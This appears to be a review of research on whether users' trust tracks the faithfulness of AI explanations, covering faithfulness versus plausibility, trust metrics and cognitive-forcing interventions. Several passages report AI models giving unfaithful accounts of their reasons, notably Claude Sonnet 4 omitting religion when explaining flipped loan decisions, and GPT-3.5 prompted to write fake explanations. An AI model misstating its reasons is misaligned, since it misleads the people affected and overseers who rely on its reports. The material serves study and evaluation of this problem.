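# Interventions that make user trust track the faithfulness of AI explanations

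## Faithful explanations, convincing explanations and what users trust

AI systems often give a reason along with an answer, and the word "explanation" covers several forms of this. A credit-scoring model may come with a list of the entries that counted most against an applicant. A language model can write a self-explanation of its own answer, such as a chatbot's paragraph about why it recommended one drug over another. A reasoning model (a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers) may show those steps, called a reasoning trace, or a summary of them. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis from the University of Copenhagen, works with the same three forms: highlighted parts of the input, explanations in ordinary prose, and step-by-step reasoning.

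An AI's explanation is not guaranteed to describe what produced its answer, and users often fail to notice when it does not. Researchers have therefore tried to make users' trust depend on whether an explanation is accurate about the model. Some interventions make users reason first, or delay and shorten the explanation. Others display a score or teach people how explanations go wrong. Researchers who disagree with this approach would rather help users check the answer and leave the explanation alone. "Trust" and "faithful" each have several meanings in this dispute, which is hard to follow unless they are distinguished.

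### Faithfulness, plausibility and correctness

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what led the model to its answer. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person. Correctness refers only to the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that researchers in natural language processing often confused faithfulness with plausibility or did not say which they were measuring. Inconsistent terms add to the confusion. Faithfulness is also called "fidelity", "transparency" and "descriptive accuracy", and plausibility is also called "persuasiveness".

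"Faithful" has a second technical meaning, which concerns whether an output matches its source. Researchers in summarisation and image captioning call a summary faithful when the source text supports it and a caption faithful when it matches the picture. A summary can be completely faithful in this sense while the model's account of how it chose what to include is false.

Faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation short enough to read leaves out most of the computation, so Jacovi and Goldberg expect that nobody will ever find a strictly faithful one, and they ask instead when an explanation is faithful enough to be useful. Researchers who sort explanations into "faithful" and "unfaithful" are choosing a threshold on that scale. Jacovi and Goldberg also hold that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, since anyone who understood the model that well would not need one.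 This is nearly right. Reading an explanation tells a loan officer only how plausible it is, though she can learn something about what influenced the model's decision by experimenting, for example by resubmitting an application with one detail changed.

### Four cases of a refused loan

Suppose a bank uses a language model to advise its loan officers. The model recommends a refusal, and the stated reason is that the applicant's debts are too high for her income. Call the refusal right if she would in fact have failed to repay. (The example is invented.)

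In the simplest case, the explanation is faithful and the refusal is right. The applicant's debts are heavy, and the debt figure led the model to refuse her. If instead a clerk typed 40,000 for a debt of 4,000, the refusal is wrong, but the explanation is still faithful because it cites the figure the model relied on. It also shows the applicant what to correct.

The explanation can also be unfaithful when the refusal is right. If the applicant has heavy debts and would have defaulted, but the model refused her because of her postcode, a letter citing her debts describes her finances correctly but misstates the model's reason. An officer who checks the refusal will find nothing wrong with it. The model may then refuse another applicant from the same street who owes very little. If his letter also cites debt, the explanation is unfaithful and the refusal is wrong. He may spend a year paying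 off a small loan, apply again, and get the same answer.

In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) single out two cases that are easy to confuse: a wrong answer with a faithful explanation, and a convincing explanation that hides what determined the model's answer. Whether the answer is right or wrong, a faithful explanation can sound odd, and an unfaithful one can sound like sensible banking practice.

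Unfaithful loan explanations also occur in real models. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, a language model made by Anthropic, act as a loan officer on 2,500 synthetic applications, each in two versions that differed in the applicant's religious affiliation. In the pair they print, the finances are identical, yet the model rejected one version and approved the other. It treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern when it rejected the application, but said the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio when it approved it. Neither explanation gives religion as a reason. Across all applications, the model approved the minority-religion version 3.7 percentage points more often, and where the decision flipped, it cited religion in only 12.4% of responses.

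Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic shift in decisions, fair or unfair, and they concede that using another language model to rewrite the applications may have introduced unintended differences. Their result concerns the faithfulness of the model's reasoning. They did not test whether readers would notice the omission or whether either decision was correct.

### Whether an explanation should aim to convince

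If plausibility is what readers see, developers have a motive to increase it. Some of the literature also treats plausibility as desirable. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of methods for evaluating explanations, lists agreement with human expectations among the properties explanations should have, partly because it improves acceptance.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, argue that pursuing plausibility is an ethical matter. People explain things to teach, to assign blame, to let a listener check their thinking, or to persuade, which serves the explainer. The officer who asks why the model refused wants to understand the decision, not to be convinced of it, even if it is right. A developer who optimises for plausibility has therefore built a system whose goal conflicts with its user's. Jacovi and Goldberg compare a wrong answer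 from a system that isn't optimised for plausibility to an innocent mistake, and one from a system that is to a lie.

They illustrate this with an invented review that calls a film about the history of Iran interesting and is disappointed only that it is so short. A model scores the review as negative because of the word "Iran". Its developers trained it to highlight the words people would highlight, and people avoid citing a country's name as a reason for disliking a film. Because of this training for plausibility, the model highlights "disappointed" instead, which hides the real reason for its score.

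"Lie" is a strong word for software, but the conflict of goals is enough to support the argument without it. Other papers are more favourable to plausibility. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) reports that users never expressed a wish to understand algorithmic mechanics, and suggests that they may benefit more from an explanation that fits their context than from an exhaustive one. That is probably true of mechanics, but a refused applicant may still care whether her postcode decided the outcome. The same paper distinguishes plausibility from faithfulness to the model, factual truth and validity in the domain, and treats it as one of several requirements. *Rubrik's Cube* (2025), which proposes a rubric for grading explanations, lets graders mark down implausible evidence but acknowledges the worry that this criterion might encourage deception.

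Whether an explanation needs to be faithful depends on how the user treats it. Herrewijnen and colleagues want people to treat self-explanations as arguments to evaluate critically, and they also write that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. These positions are compatible because they apply to different uses of the text. An officer who checks the explanation against the file can find it useful as an argument whatever its origin, but if she takes it as a report of why the model refused, it needs to reflect the model's actual reasons.

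Users could also misread a faithful explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg examined systems in which one component selects words from a text and a second component answers using only those words. The highlighted words are a faithful explanation in the sense that the second component received nothing else. But the first component could convey an answer through the pattern of its selections, regardless of what the words mean. When they trained a separate classifier on this pattern alone, it predicted one system's verdicts on film reviews 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They do not claim that the system used this signal, only that nothing ruled it out. A reader who assumes that the highlighted words mattered for their meaning could therefore be wrong.

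### Trust in the answer and trust in the explanation

A user can trust a model's decision but doubt the reason given for it, or the other way round. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) argue that trusting a model always means trusting it to keep a particular commitment, which they call a contract. One contract is that its answers are correct, another is that it treats people of different races equally, and a third is that its explanation describes what led to the answer. Evidence about one contract may have no bearing on another.

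A thought experiment by Jacovi and Goldberg shows that explanations can help users decide which answers to trust even when they are entirely unfaithful. Imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon find the punctuation suspicious, reject those answers, and make better decisions than before. Yet every highlight misrepresents what the model used. An experiment that measured only users' decisions would show a real improvement in their trust in answers, but would not reveal that the explanations were unfaithful.

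Users often have little need for a model's reasons, for example when they ask a chatbot for a train time and can check the timetable. The reasons matter when a user wants to predict what the model will do next, contest what it has done, or find out whether it relies on something it should not.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) offers encouraging evidence on prediction. It found that a model's self-explanations raised other models' accuracy in predicting its behaviour by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points. For the best models, explanations corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. The predictors were language models, so the result provides little direct evidence about human users, and the study did not test whether explanations help to detect wrong answers or whether unfaithful explanations can be detected. The result does show that self-explanations carry information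 about the model on average. This is compatible with the loan experiment, where the text left out a factor that changed only a small share of decisions.

The individual case matters more when someone contests a decision. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome there. US lending rules also put faithfulness before plausibility. *Comment for 1002.9*, from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, requires the reasons in a refusal notice to describe accurately the factors that the creditor actually considered or scored. The creditor may not leave out a principal reason. If the age of the applicant's car counted against her, the notice has to mention it, even though she may not see how it relates to creditworthiness.

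European law requires something close to this. According to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025), a mobile operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit assessment. The CJEU, the European Union's highest court, held that the company responsible must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied". The explanation must also be concise and intelligible, according to a passage of the judgment quoted by datenschutz-notizen, a German data-protection blog. Such rules give the customer no way to tell whether the company complied.

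Finding bias is the hardest of the three uses, because the factor the user is looking for is the one most likely to be missing from the explanation. *How do I fool you?* (2019) shows that an explanation can reproduce a model's outputs perfectly and still mislead. This can happen when a prohibited feature, such as ethnicity, can be reconstructed from permitted ones. The explanation then mentions only the permitted features, so a reader who checks it for the prohibited one won't find it.

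### Trust, reliance and the two gaps

Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. Reliance is what the user does, which is to accept or reject the system's answer. Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, keep the two apart because trust is only one of many influences on behaviour and is itself affected by many things besides the system's quality. A hurried officer may accept a recommendation that she would rate poorly on a questionnaire. Overreliance means accepting wrong answers, and underreliance means rejecting right ones. Visser and colleagues point out that a general drop in trust reduces overreliance but also lowers reliance overall. The goal is for people to withhold reliance when, and only when, relying on the system would be a mistake.

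The same thought applies to explanations. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues call trust warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Someone who trusts an accurate model because its interface looks expensive has unwarranted trust, though it may do no harm. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) likewise notes that trust can be appropriate without being warranted. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues' test is to measure trust, change how trustworthy the model is, and measure trust again. If trust stays the same, something other than the model's trustworthiness was causing it.

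Two simple quantities put this to work:

- The faithfulness gap is the acceptance rate for faithful explanations minus the acceptance rate for unfaithful ones. Accepting an explanation means taking it as a true account of the model's reasons. A gap of zero means that trust does not track faithfulness.
- The correctness gap is the acceptance rate for right answers minus the acceptance rate for wrong ones.

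In a hypothetical study, users see 100 faithful and 100 unfaithful explanations. With no intervention, they accept 80 of the faithful ones and 78 of the unfaithful ones. The experimenters then test two interventions.

| Invented condition | Faithful accepted (of 100) | Unfaithful accepted (of 100) | Faithfulness gap | Total accepted (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 80 | 78 | 2 points | 158 |
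| General warning | 60 | 58 | 2 points | 118 |
| Targeted help | 78 | 48 | 30 points | 126 |

Both interventions make users more sceptical. Users accept 118 explanations after the general warning and 126 with the targeted help, and a questionnaire about overall trust might not detect the difference. But the general warning makes users reject 20 more good explanations along with 20 more bad ones, and they are no better at telling which is which. With the targeted help, they reject 30 more bad explanations and two more good ones, so only this intervention makes trust track faithfulness.

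A large correctness gap does not imply a faithfulness gap. Suppose users accept or reject an answer and its explanation together, and ignore faithfulness. They accept 90% of explanations that come with right answers and 30% of those that come with wrong ones, so the correctness gap is 60 points. If half of the faithful explanations and half of the unfaithful ones come with right answers, users accept 60% of each group, and the faithfulness gap is zero.

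A gap in acceptance can also arise because faithful explanations accompany right answers more often than unfaithful ones do. Suppose 80 of the 100 faithful explanations accompany right answers, but only 20 of the 100 unfaithful ones do. The same users, behaving as before, would accept 78 faithful explanations and 42 unfaithful ones. This 36-point gap is larger than the one from the targeted help, but it comes entirely from users' ability to spot wrong answers. To test whether people can detect unfaithfulness, researchers have to compare faithful and unfaithful explanations of answers that are equally often right.

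## How users respond to unfaithful explanations when nothing is done

Several experimenters have met this condition by keeping a system's answers fixed and changing only the explanations. They measured whether participants could predict the model's decisions, how much participants said they trusted it, and whether they followed its answers. None asked participants directly whether they accepted an explanation as a true account of the model's reasons, so we have to infer the faithfulness gap without an intervention from these proxies.

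### Degrees of faithfulness

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treated faithfulness, which they call "correctness", as a matter of degree. They simulated the AI, so they knew what each decision depended on. Their 200 participants saw a jagged line with one stretch highlighted and had to predict which of two classes the AI would put it in. The experimenters had added a peak or a valley to each line, and that alone determined the class. The rest of the line varied randomly, with peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants needed the highlighting to find the one that mattered.

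For one group, the highlighting covered the correct stretch. For the other three, the experimenters shifted it sideways until it overlapped the correct stretch by 85%, 70% or 55%. Each person practised predicting the AI's decision on 20 lines, seeing the answer after each prediction, and then predicted 20 more without feedback. Researchers call this test forward simulation and use it as a stand-in for understanding. Random guessing would give a score of 50%.

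The average score was 69.0% with fully faithful highlighting, 62.5% at 85% overlap, 54.4% at 70% and 52.5% at 55%. It is unclear whether the drop to 85% overlap lowered scores, since the confidence interval runs from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. The loss at 70% is clear. Going from 70% to 55% made no detectable difference, and Baer and colleagues could rule out a further loss of ten points or more. They infer a threshold between 70% and 100%.

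The averages hide large differences between people. With fully faithful highlighting, 23 of 51 people correctly predicted at least 80% of the decisions, while many others stayed near chance. When the highlighting was 70% or 55% faithful, nobody scored above 75%. Unfaithful highlighting mostly kept people from working out the rule, so it had little effect on the scores of those who would have missed it anyway.

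Participants had only a rough sense of how well they understood the AI. In the fully faithful group, 59% agreed that they understood how it works. In the group with 55% overlap, 37% still agreed, although that group's predictions were barely better than chance. Participants' ratings of the explanations correlated with their scores only when the highlighting was fully faithful, and then only weakly to moderately. In the other groups, participants who felt the explanation had helped were hardly more likely to have learned anything.

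The experiment tested how well people understood the model. It does not show whether people spot wrong answers, because the simulated AI was always right. Baer and colleagues also did not ask anyone to judge whether an explanation was faithful. Without a group that saw no highlighting, the experiment cannot show whether the shifted highlighting misled people or was merely useless to them. Still, participants received 20 rounds of immediate feedback on what the AI had decided, which few users of real products get, and more than a third of those with the worst explanations still thought they understood the AI.

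### Reported trust and behaviour

Earlier experimenters mostly compared good explanations with plainly bad ones and asked about trust. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, recruited 327 people, of whom 286 gave valid data. Participants acted as social media administrators and labelled 15 tweets as offensive or inoffensive, then labelled the same tweets again with a classifier's verdict next to each. Depending on the group, the classifier was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time.

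Some groups also saw four highlighted words as an explanation. The high-fidelity version highlighted the words that had most influenced the classifier, while the low-fidelity version highlighted words chosen at random. When the experimenters gave the most accurate classifier only the highlighted words, it repeated its original verdict 98% of the time for the high-fidelity words and 74% for the random ones. Chance would give 50%, so even the random words carried some information about the verdict.

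The experimenters measured trust with a 19-item questionnaire and counted how often people changed their own label to match the classifier's.

| Explanation shown | Reported trust (average score) | Changed a wrong label to the classifier's right one | Changed a right label to the classifier's wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-fidelity words | 2.7 | 32% | 36% |
| Random words | 2.7 | 19% | 17% |
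| None | 3.0 | 26% | 6% |

Reported trust did not differ between the two kinds of explanation, but people followed the classifier more often when its explanations were faithful. They did so even when it was wrong, so their greater compliance doesn't establish that their behaviour tracked faithfulness. Without an explanation, people adopted the classifier's right labels 20 points more often than its wrong ones, but with either kind of explanation that difference was close to zero. These figures suggest that faithful explanations made people more compliant but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

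These figures are uncertain, however. The classifier was so accurate that each participant had only about one chance to follow it when it was wrong. With roughly 32 people in each group, the difference between 36% and 17% is about six people. Papenmeier and colleagues call their behavioural measure ambiguous and say it needs validation.

Trust scores on the questionnaire did sometimes differ with the faithfulness of the explanations. For the classifier that was right 76% of the time, reported trust was 2.6 with high-fidelity words and 2.2 with random ones. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that frequent errors make people more attentive. For the classifier that was nearly always wrong, trust was about 2.0 whatever the explanation. The accuracy of the answers affected trust more than the faithfulness of the explanations did.

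Newer studies also find that reported trust is a weak predictor of what people do, though none of the following varied faithfulness. In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026) reports that trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people agreed with the AI. That figure is hard to interpret because trust and agreement were negatively correlated within each of the three explanation conditions. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) likewise reports that its two signals of trust pointed in different directions. It used only recommendations that matched the real outcome, so it doesn't show whether developers would have caught a wrong one. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) measures reliance instead of reported trust, citing criticism that questionnaires are unreliable and open to bias. But reliance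 concerns the AI's answer, so it reveals little about whether users believe the stated reason.

### Unfaithful explanations that look right

An unfaithful explanation can look exactly like what the reader hoped to see. *How do I fool you?* reports an experiment on this case. The researchers built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender, which law students had said it should not use. They then showed 41 of the students either the model itself or one of three explanations of it, and asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

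Most people who saw the model refused, as did most who saw an explanation that mentioned race and gender. When the explanation left out race and gender, most said yes. Even more said yes when it also cited factors they considered relevant, such as earlier failures to appear in court. All three explanations reproduced at least 97% of the model's outputs, and the researchers had warned everyone that the explanations were correlational. Each group had only about ten people, so the exact percentages mean little, but the difference was very large.

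The students' reasoning was sensible. They looked for prohibited factors, found none and approved the model. They based their trust on the content of the explanation and had no way to know that it was misleading. The result concerns trust in a model as a whole, since the students did not judge individual answers. They also were not asked whether the explanation was faithful.

Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity*, found the opposite reaction. They asked 160 people yes-or-no questions about cooking videos, such as whether the person cut an orange on a plate. Three of the four groups also saw a system's answers, which were right for 16 of the 20 questions. One of these three groups saw no explanations. Another saw the system's real explanations, which marked the relevant parts of the video and listed the actions, objects and places the system had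 detected there. The third saw explanations the system had produced for other questions, after the experimenters checked that none of them happened to be helpful.

People who saw the real explanations made fewer mistakes than those who saw none, while people who saw the borrowed explanations made more. The borrowed-explanation group also agreed with the system less often than either of the other groups, even though the system gave all three the same answers, and worked faster than the group without explanations. Nourani and colleagues think people in this group lost trust in the system and were quick to dismiss its output. Since the system was usually right, the bad explanations led to underreliance.

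This experiment mainly measured whether people could tell right answers from wrong ones. Participants also rated the borrowed explanations as less useful, which is some evidence that they noticed a problem with the explanations themselves. But this did not help them understand the system, since the three groups that had seen its answers were about equally good at predicting how it would answer 20 new questions. The experimenters suspect that people needed more time with the system, and more examples of its mistakes, to learn how it worked.

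The law students accepted misleading explanations and the video reviewers rejected them, probably because of how the explanations looked. The reviewers could open the marked part of the video and see that nobody was cutting an orange. The law students had nothing to check the explanation against, and it matched what they wanted to hear. Baer and colleagues describe three other experiments, on birds, architectural styles and logic puzzles, in which wrong explanations lowered people's accuracy. They object that these explanations, too, were clearly wrong and that participants could use their own knowledge to detect errors.

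In most of this work, the unfaithful explanations were also less plausible. If people trust such explanations less, they may only be reacting to the implausibility. Testing whether users respond to faithfulness itself requires unfaithful explanations that are as plausible as faithful ones. Language models easily produce fluent explanations, so experiments on their self-explanations are especially relevant.

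### One response at a time or several side by side

Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024), in *Why Would You Suggest That?*, asked 99 people to imagine they were reporters choosing a headline with help from AI assistants. Participants read a short extract from an article and then 11 suggested responses, most of them written by GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. Some responses contained only a headline, and others also included the model's explanation of its choice. For two of the responses, the experimenters had told the model to give a fake explanation that differed from the logic it had actually followed.

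Participants first saw the responses one at a time and rated each on a five-point scale for items including "I trust this assistant." They then ranked small groups of the same responses by trustworthiness. Everyone did this for two articles.

In the ratings, trust averaged close to 4 out of 5 and did not differ significantly between types of response, including fake and ordinary explanations. In the rankings, the same people placed the fake explanations below the ordinary ones, a difference far too large to be chance. They still ranked a fake explanation above a response that contained only a claim of deep thought and no reason.

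Sharma and colleagues conclude that people may be able to identify misleading responses when they can compare them, but are poor at detecting deception in a single response. The method of measurement may explain part of this difference. Ranking forces people to put one response above another, so it picks up slight preferences that ratings miss when every response scores about 4 out of 5. The ratings did not differ significantly, but Sharma and colleagues report no test that would rule out a small difference. However, participants rated the responses in a single sitting and could remember the earlier ones. If they noticed little under those conditions, someone who sees only one response will probably notice less.

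In the earlier finding, people's self-reports distinguished good explanations from bad ones when they had explanations to compare, as in the rankings, but not otherwise. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), which tests whether explanations such as reasoning traces lead people to accept wrong answers, slightly overstates this finding by taking it as a sign that self-reported trust does not distinguish good explanations from bad ones.

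Most products give users no second explanation to compare with the first. A chatbot normally shows one answer with one explanation, so its users are in the same position as Sharma and colleagues' participants when they gave ratings. A developer who tests explanations by asking people to rank several versions may find that they rank the fake ones clearly lower, and wrongly expect customers to notice fake explanations too.

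Showing users two explanations would not necessarily solve the problem, because comparison helps only if the more faithful explanation also looks better. *Trust Me on This* (2026) found that people shown two responses, one objectively better, did not always trust the better one, though it studied the quality of responses rather than the faithfulness of explanations. Two explanations from the same model may also leave out the same thing. If the bank's model refuses applicants because of their postcode, it could give one explanation about debt and another about income, without mentioning the postcode in either. Comparing applicants would be more useful. In the loan experiment with Claude Sonnet 4, only a comparison of two applications exposed the model's inconsistency, but an applicant sees only her own.

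A more basic weakness of the headline experiment is that it compared the model's ordinary explanations with ones the model wrote when told to make something up. Sharma and colleagues did not establish what had led the model to any of its headlines. They assumed that the ordinary explanations were accurate, and they name this as a key limitation. Some of those explanations may have been unfaithful too, and some of the made-up ones may have been partly true by accident.

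Asking a model for a fake explanation could also make the text sound strange. One of the two fake explanations referred to unrelated headlines that the experimenters had picked at random, and participants named irrelevant information as a reason for distrust. Readers get no such clue when a model cites debt and omits religion. Seeing responses side by side could therefore help much less when a model gives an unfaithful explanation without being asked to.

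The experiment measured trust only by what people said about an imaginary job in which they had nothing to lose. It also could not measure whether they could spot wrong answers, because a headline is not right or wrong in the way a loan decision can be.

### The baseline faithfulness gap

Reading a model's reasons correctly is separate from trusting them. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, asked participants which steps in a reasoning trace had influenced later ones. They determined the correct answers with counterfactual measurements, which compare what happens with what would have happened if a step had been different. Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Even on questions where participants largely agreed with one another, the majority's choice was right only 42% of the time.

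Levy and colleagues did not test whether participants accept unfaithful traces or detect wrong answers. But a reader who cannot tell which steps mattered has little basis for judging whether a trace is faithful. Their result fits Jacovi and Goldberg's view that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation.

The faithfulness gap is therefore probably close to zero when an unfaithful explanation sounds sensible and users see it by itself. The gap could even be negative if the unfaithful explanation is more convincing, as it was for the law students. When an explanation visibly conflicts with the input, the gap is probably well above zero, although Nourani and colleagues' participants seem to have judged the answers more harshly too because of the bad explanations.

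None of these experiments measured the gap directly, and the evidence for each part of the estimate is thin. For self-explanations, the estimate of roughly zero rests largely on 99 people's ratings of headlines by GPT-3.5, a model several generations old. Newer models may write unfaithful explanations that are harder to notice, and people who have used chatbots for years may have become more suspicious of them. A study testing whether an intervention widens the gap needs its own control group, because no earlier study provides a baseline.

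## Making users think before they accept an explanation

Unfaithful explanations may succeed partly because people hardly read them. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argue in *To Trust or to Think* that users seldom examine what an explanation contains. They instead form an overall impression of the system's competence, which the mere presence of an explanation improves. On this view, a better explanation achieves little unless the interface also makes people reason before they accept the AI's answer. Researchers call a step that does this a cognitive forcing function.

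Researchers who favour cognitive forcing mainly want users to catch wrong answers. Recognising an unfaithful explanation is harder, and more thought may not be enough.

### The theory behind cognitive forcing

Cognitive forcing comes from medicine. Doctors who make a wrong diagnosis often know enough to make the right one, but are misled by a bias or handle the information poorly. Medical schools can warn trainees about these biases. Cognitive forcing instead interrupts doctors while they are deciding, with a checklist, a pause (a "diagnostic time-out") or a requirement to rule out another diagnosis. Buçinca and colleagues cite studies in which such interruptions improved diagnoses more than training did. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), who tested forcing functions in AI-assisted writing, trace the approach to aviation as well.

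The rationale for forcing functions comes from dual-process theory in psychology, which distinguishes fast, automatic thinking based on rules of thumb from slow, deliberate thinking that takes effort. People make most decisions with fast thinking, usually with good results. Buçinca and colleagues do not regard this as a fault, since experts also rely on patterns they have learned to recognise. But designers of AI explanations tend to assume that users will think slowly about every explanation. Because that is tiring, users are more likely to adopt a rule such as "this system is usually right" and apply it to each new answer. Forcing functions are meant to interrupt this habit.

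There is some evidence that people are more likely to accept an AI's answer when they trust the AI more. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) had people answer 30 questions each with help from a simulated AI. On every question, participants chose an answer, saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence, and then made a final choice. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. When the AI disagreed with a participant's first choice, the trust rating from the previous question correlated strongly with whether the participant switched (0.80 to 0.95).

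Those correlations overstate how predictable individuals are, because Srinivasan and Thomason calculated them from the average behaviour at each trust rating. The result suggests that people carry a general attitude from one answer to the next. But participants in this part of the research saw no written explanations, so the result is not evidence that they would have ignored one.

Ghosh and colleagues observed reading habits more directly by interviewing 12 people who thought aloud while reviewing AI-written drafts, each of which came with the AI's plan for writing it. Four read the plan first and used it to judge the draft, five concentrated on the draft, and three used the plan mainly for reference. When an on-screen question required participants to consider the plan, they often inspected steps they had previously skipped. Twelve interviews can't establish how common this is, but they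 show that an interface can direct people's attention to an explanation.

Inattention may also be a sensible response to the effort of checking the AI. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), which proposes an interface to make writers reflect on AI suggestions, describes research that found explanations can stop people from blindly accepting wrong suggestions, but only if they make checking the AI easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. In both accounts effort is the obstacle, but if this one is right, designers could make checking easier instead of compelling people to think.

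### The meal experiment

Much of the later work builds on an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues. They analysed results from 199 people in the United States, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. For each photograph of a meal, participants had to identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with a low-carbohydrate ingredient of similar flavour. They made each choice from a list of about ten, so someone guessing would pick the right ingredient to remove about 10% of the time and get both choices right about 1% of the time.

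The experimenters simulated the AI to control its mistakes. It identified the right ingredient to remove in 75% of the meals. In the rest, it failed to recognise the most carbohydrate-rich ingredient in the photograph and recommended replacing one with little carbohydrate. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised and four possible replacements, with the reduction in carbohydrate and the similarity in flavour for each.

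In one condition, participants worked without the AI. In two others, which served as the comparison for forcing, they saw the recommendation and explanation immediately. One of these also displayed the AI's confidence when it was uncertain. The three forcing designs used the same recommendation and explanation but changed how participants reached them:

- **On demand:** Participants saw the advice only if they clicked a button.
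- **Update:** Participants made their own decision first, then saw the advice and could change their minds.
- **Wait:** Participants had to wait 30 seconds for the advice while a message told them that the AI was processing the image.

None of these designs asked people to criticise the AI's reasoning. Ghosh and colleagues mistakenly describe the experiment as requiring participants to consider why a suggestion might be wrong.

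Each participant worked under two conditions, one in each half of the experiment, and the AI made three mistakes in each half. Buçinca and colleagues then compared the forcing designs as a group with the two plain designs.

| Measure | No AI | Plain explanations | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient removed, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient removed, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
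| AI's wrong ingredient removed | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Whole decision right, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Whole decision right, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| AI's whole wrong decision accepted | n/a | 30% | 26% |

Making people think first helped most when they chose which ingredient to remove. When the AI was wrong, they followed it less often and chose correctly more than three times as often, but they still did much worse than people who had no AI. For the whole decision, overreliance fell from 30% to 26%, which could easily be chance, although people got more of these decisions right.

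Forcing people to think did not improve their average accuracy across all meals. Since they did better when the AI was wrong, they must have done somewhat worse when it was right. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that in those cases they removed the right ingredient 67% of the time instead of 72%.

The experiment also did not test the theory's central claim. People followed bad advice less often, but they may not have read the explanations any more carefully. In the on-demand design, some may never have clicked the button. In the update design, some may have kept their first answer out of stubbornness. Either behavior would bring their results closer to the 49% that people achieved without the AI, even if they thought no more about the explanation. Buçinca and colleagues also found no significant differences among the three forcing designs, so the results do not show which one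 to use. People found the forcing designs more complex than the plain ones, and those with a high need for cognition benefited most.

All of these results concern wrong answers. The experiment included no unfaithful explanations, so it could not measure a faithfulness gap. Each explanation gave the figures the simulated system used to rank replacements and listed the ingredients the AI had supposedly recognised. If the AI missed the rice in a photograph, the rice was also missing from its list, so anyone who compared the list with the photograph could find the mistake. The same is true of the loan refused because of a clerk's typing error, where the stated reason includes the wrong figure.

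### Partial explanations

Later researchers tried to build the forcing into the explanation. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (De Jong, Paananen and colleagues, 2025) tested partial explanations, which leave out some of the AI's reasoning so that the user has to work out the rest. Ghosh and colleagues count this among the approaches that have reduced overreliance, again meaning reliance on wrong answers.

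Partial explanations could undermine faithfulness, because a user who works out the missing part may supply her own reason and attribute it to the model. Suppose the bank's model refuses a loan, and the explanation mentions only the applicant's debts. A loan officer can fill in the rest from what she knows about lending. Her version may be more convincing than the original, but it tells her nothing new about why the model refused. Researchers need to test for this separately, because a study of wrong answers would not reveal it.

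### Explanations and pauses adapted to trust

A forcing function that appears every time may slow people down when they are already being careful. Srinivasan and Thomason therefore intervened only when a participant's reported trust was very high or very low. In their studies, people with university degrees answered science questions and doctors diagnosed synthetic patients. The doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. These figures cover only cases where the doctor and the AI initially disagreed.

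When trust fell below 5 out of 10, the system added a short argument for its answer. This reduced underreliance by 13% to 31%, depending on the task and on whether the AI overstated its confidence. Participants also had to wait 15 seconds before making their final choice, so the wait may explain part of the reduction. When trust rose above 8, the system instead gave reasons why its answer might be wrong. These counter-explanations reduced overreliance by 10% to 23% in high-trust cases and made final decisions more accurate.

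Showing these explanations on every question worked less well. Participants with low trust underrelied on the AI more when they always saw supporting explanations, and those with high trust did worse when they always saw counter-explanations than when they saw none. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who see an explanation every time encounter many misleading ones and stop trusting any of them, and that they may examine constant counter-explanations less closely. Both suggestions fit the idea that people stop paying attention to familiar text, but the experiment did not measure how carefully participants read.

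Srinivasan and Thomason also tested pauses without any added argument. Making people with high trust wait ten seconds after they saw the AI's answer reduced overreliance. Showing people with low trust a message that the AI was thinking, for ten seconds before its answer appeared, did not reduce underreliance. The second pause resembles the wait in the meal experiment, but they used it to make people more willing to accept advice, so its failure is weak evidence about whether such a wait can prevent overreliance.

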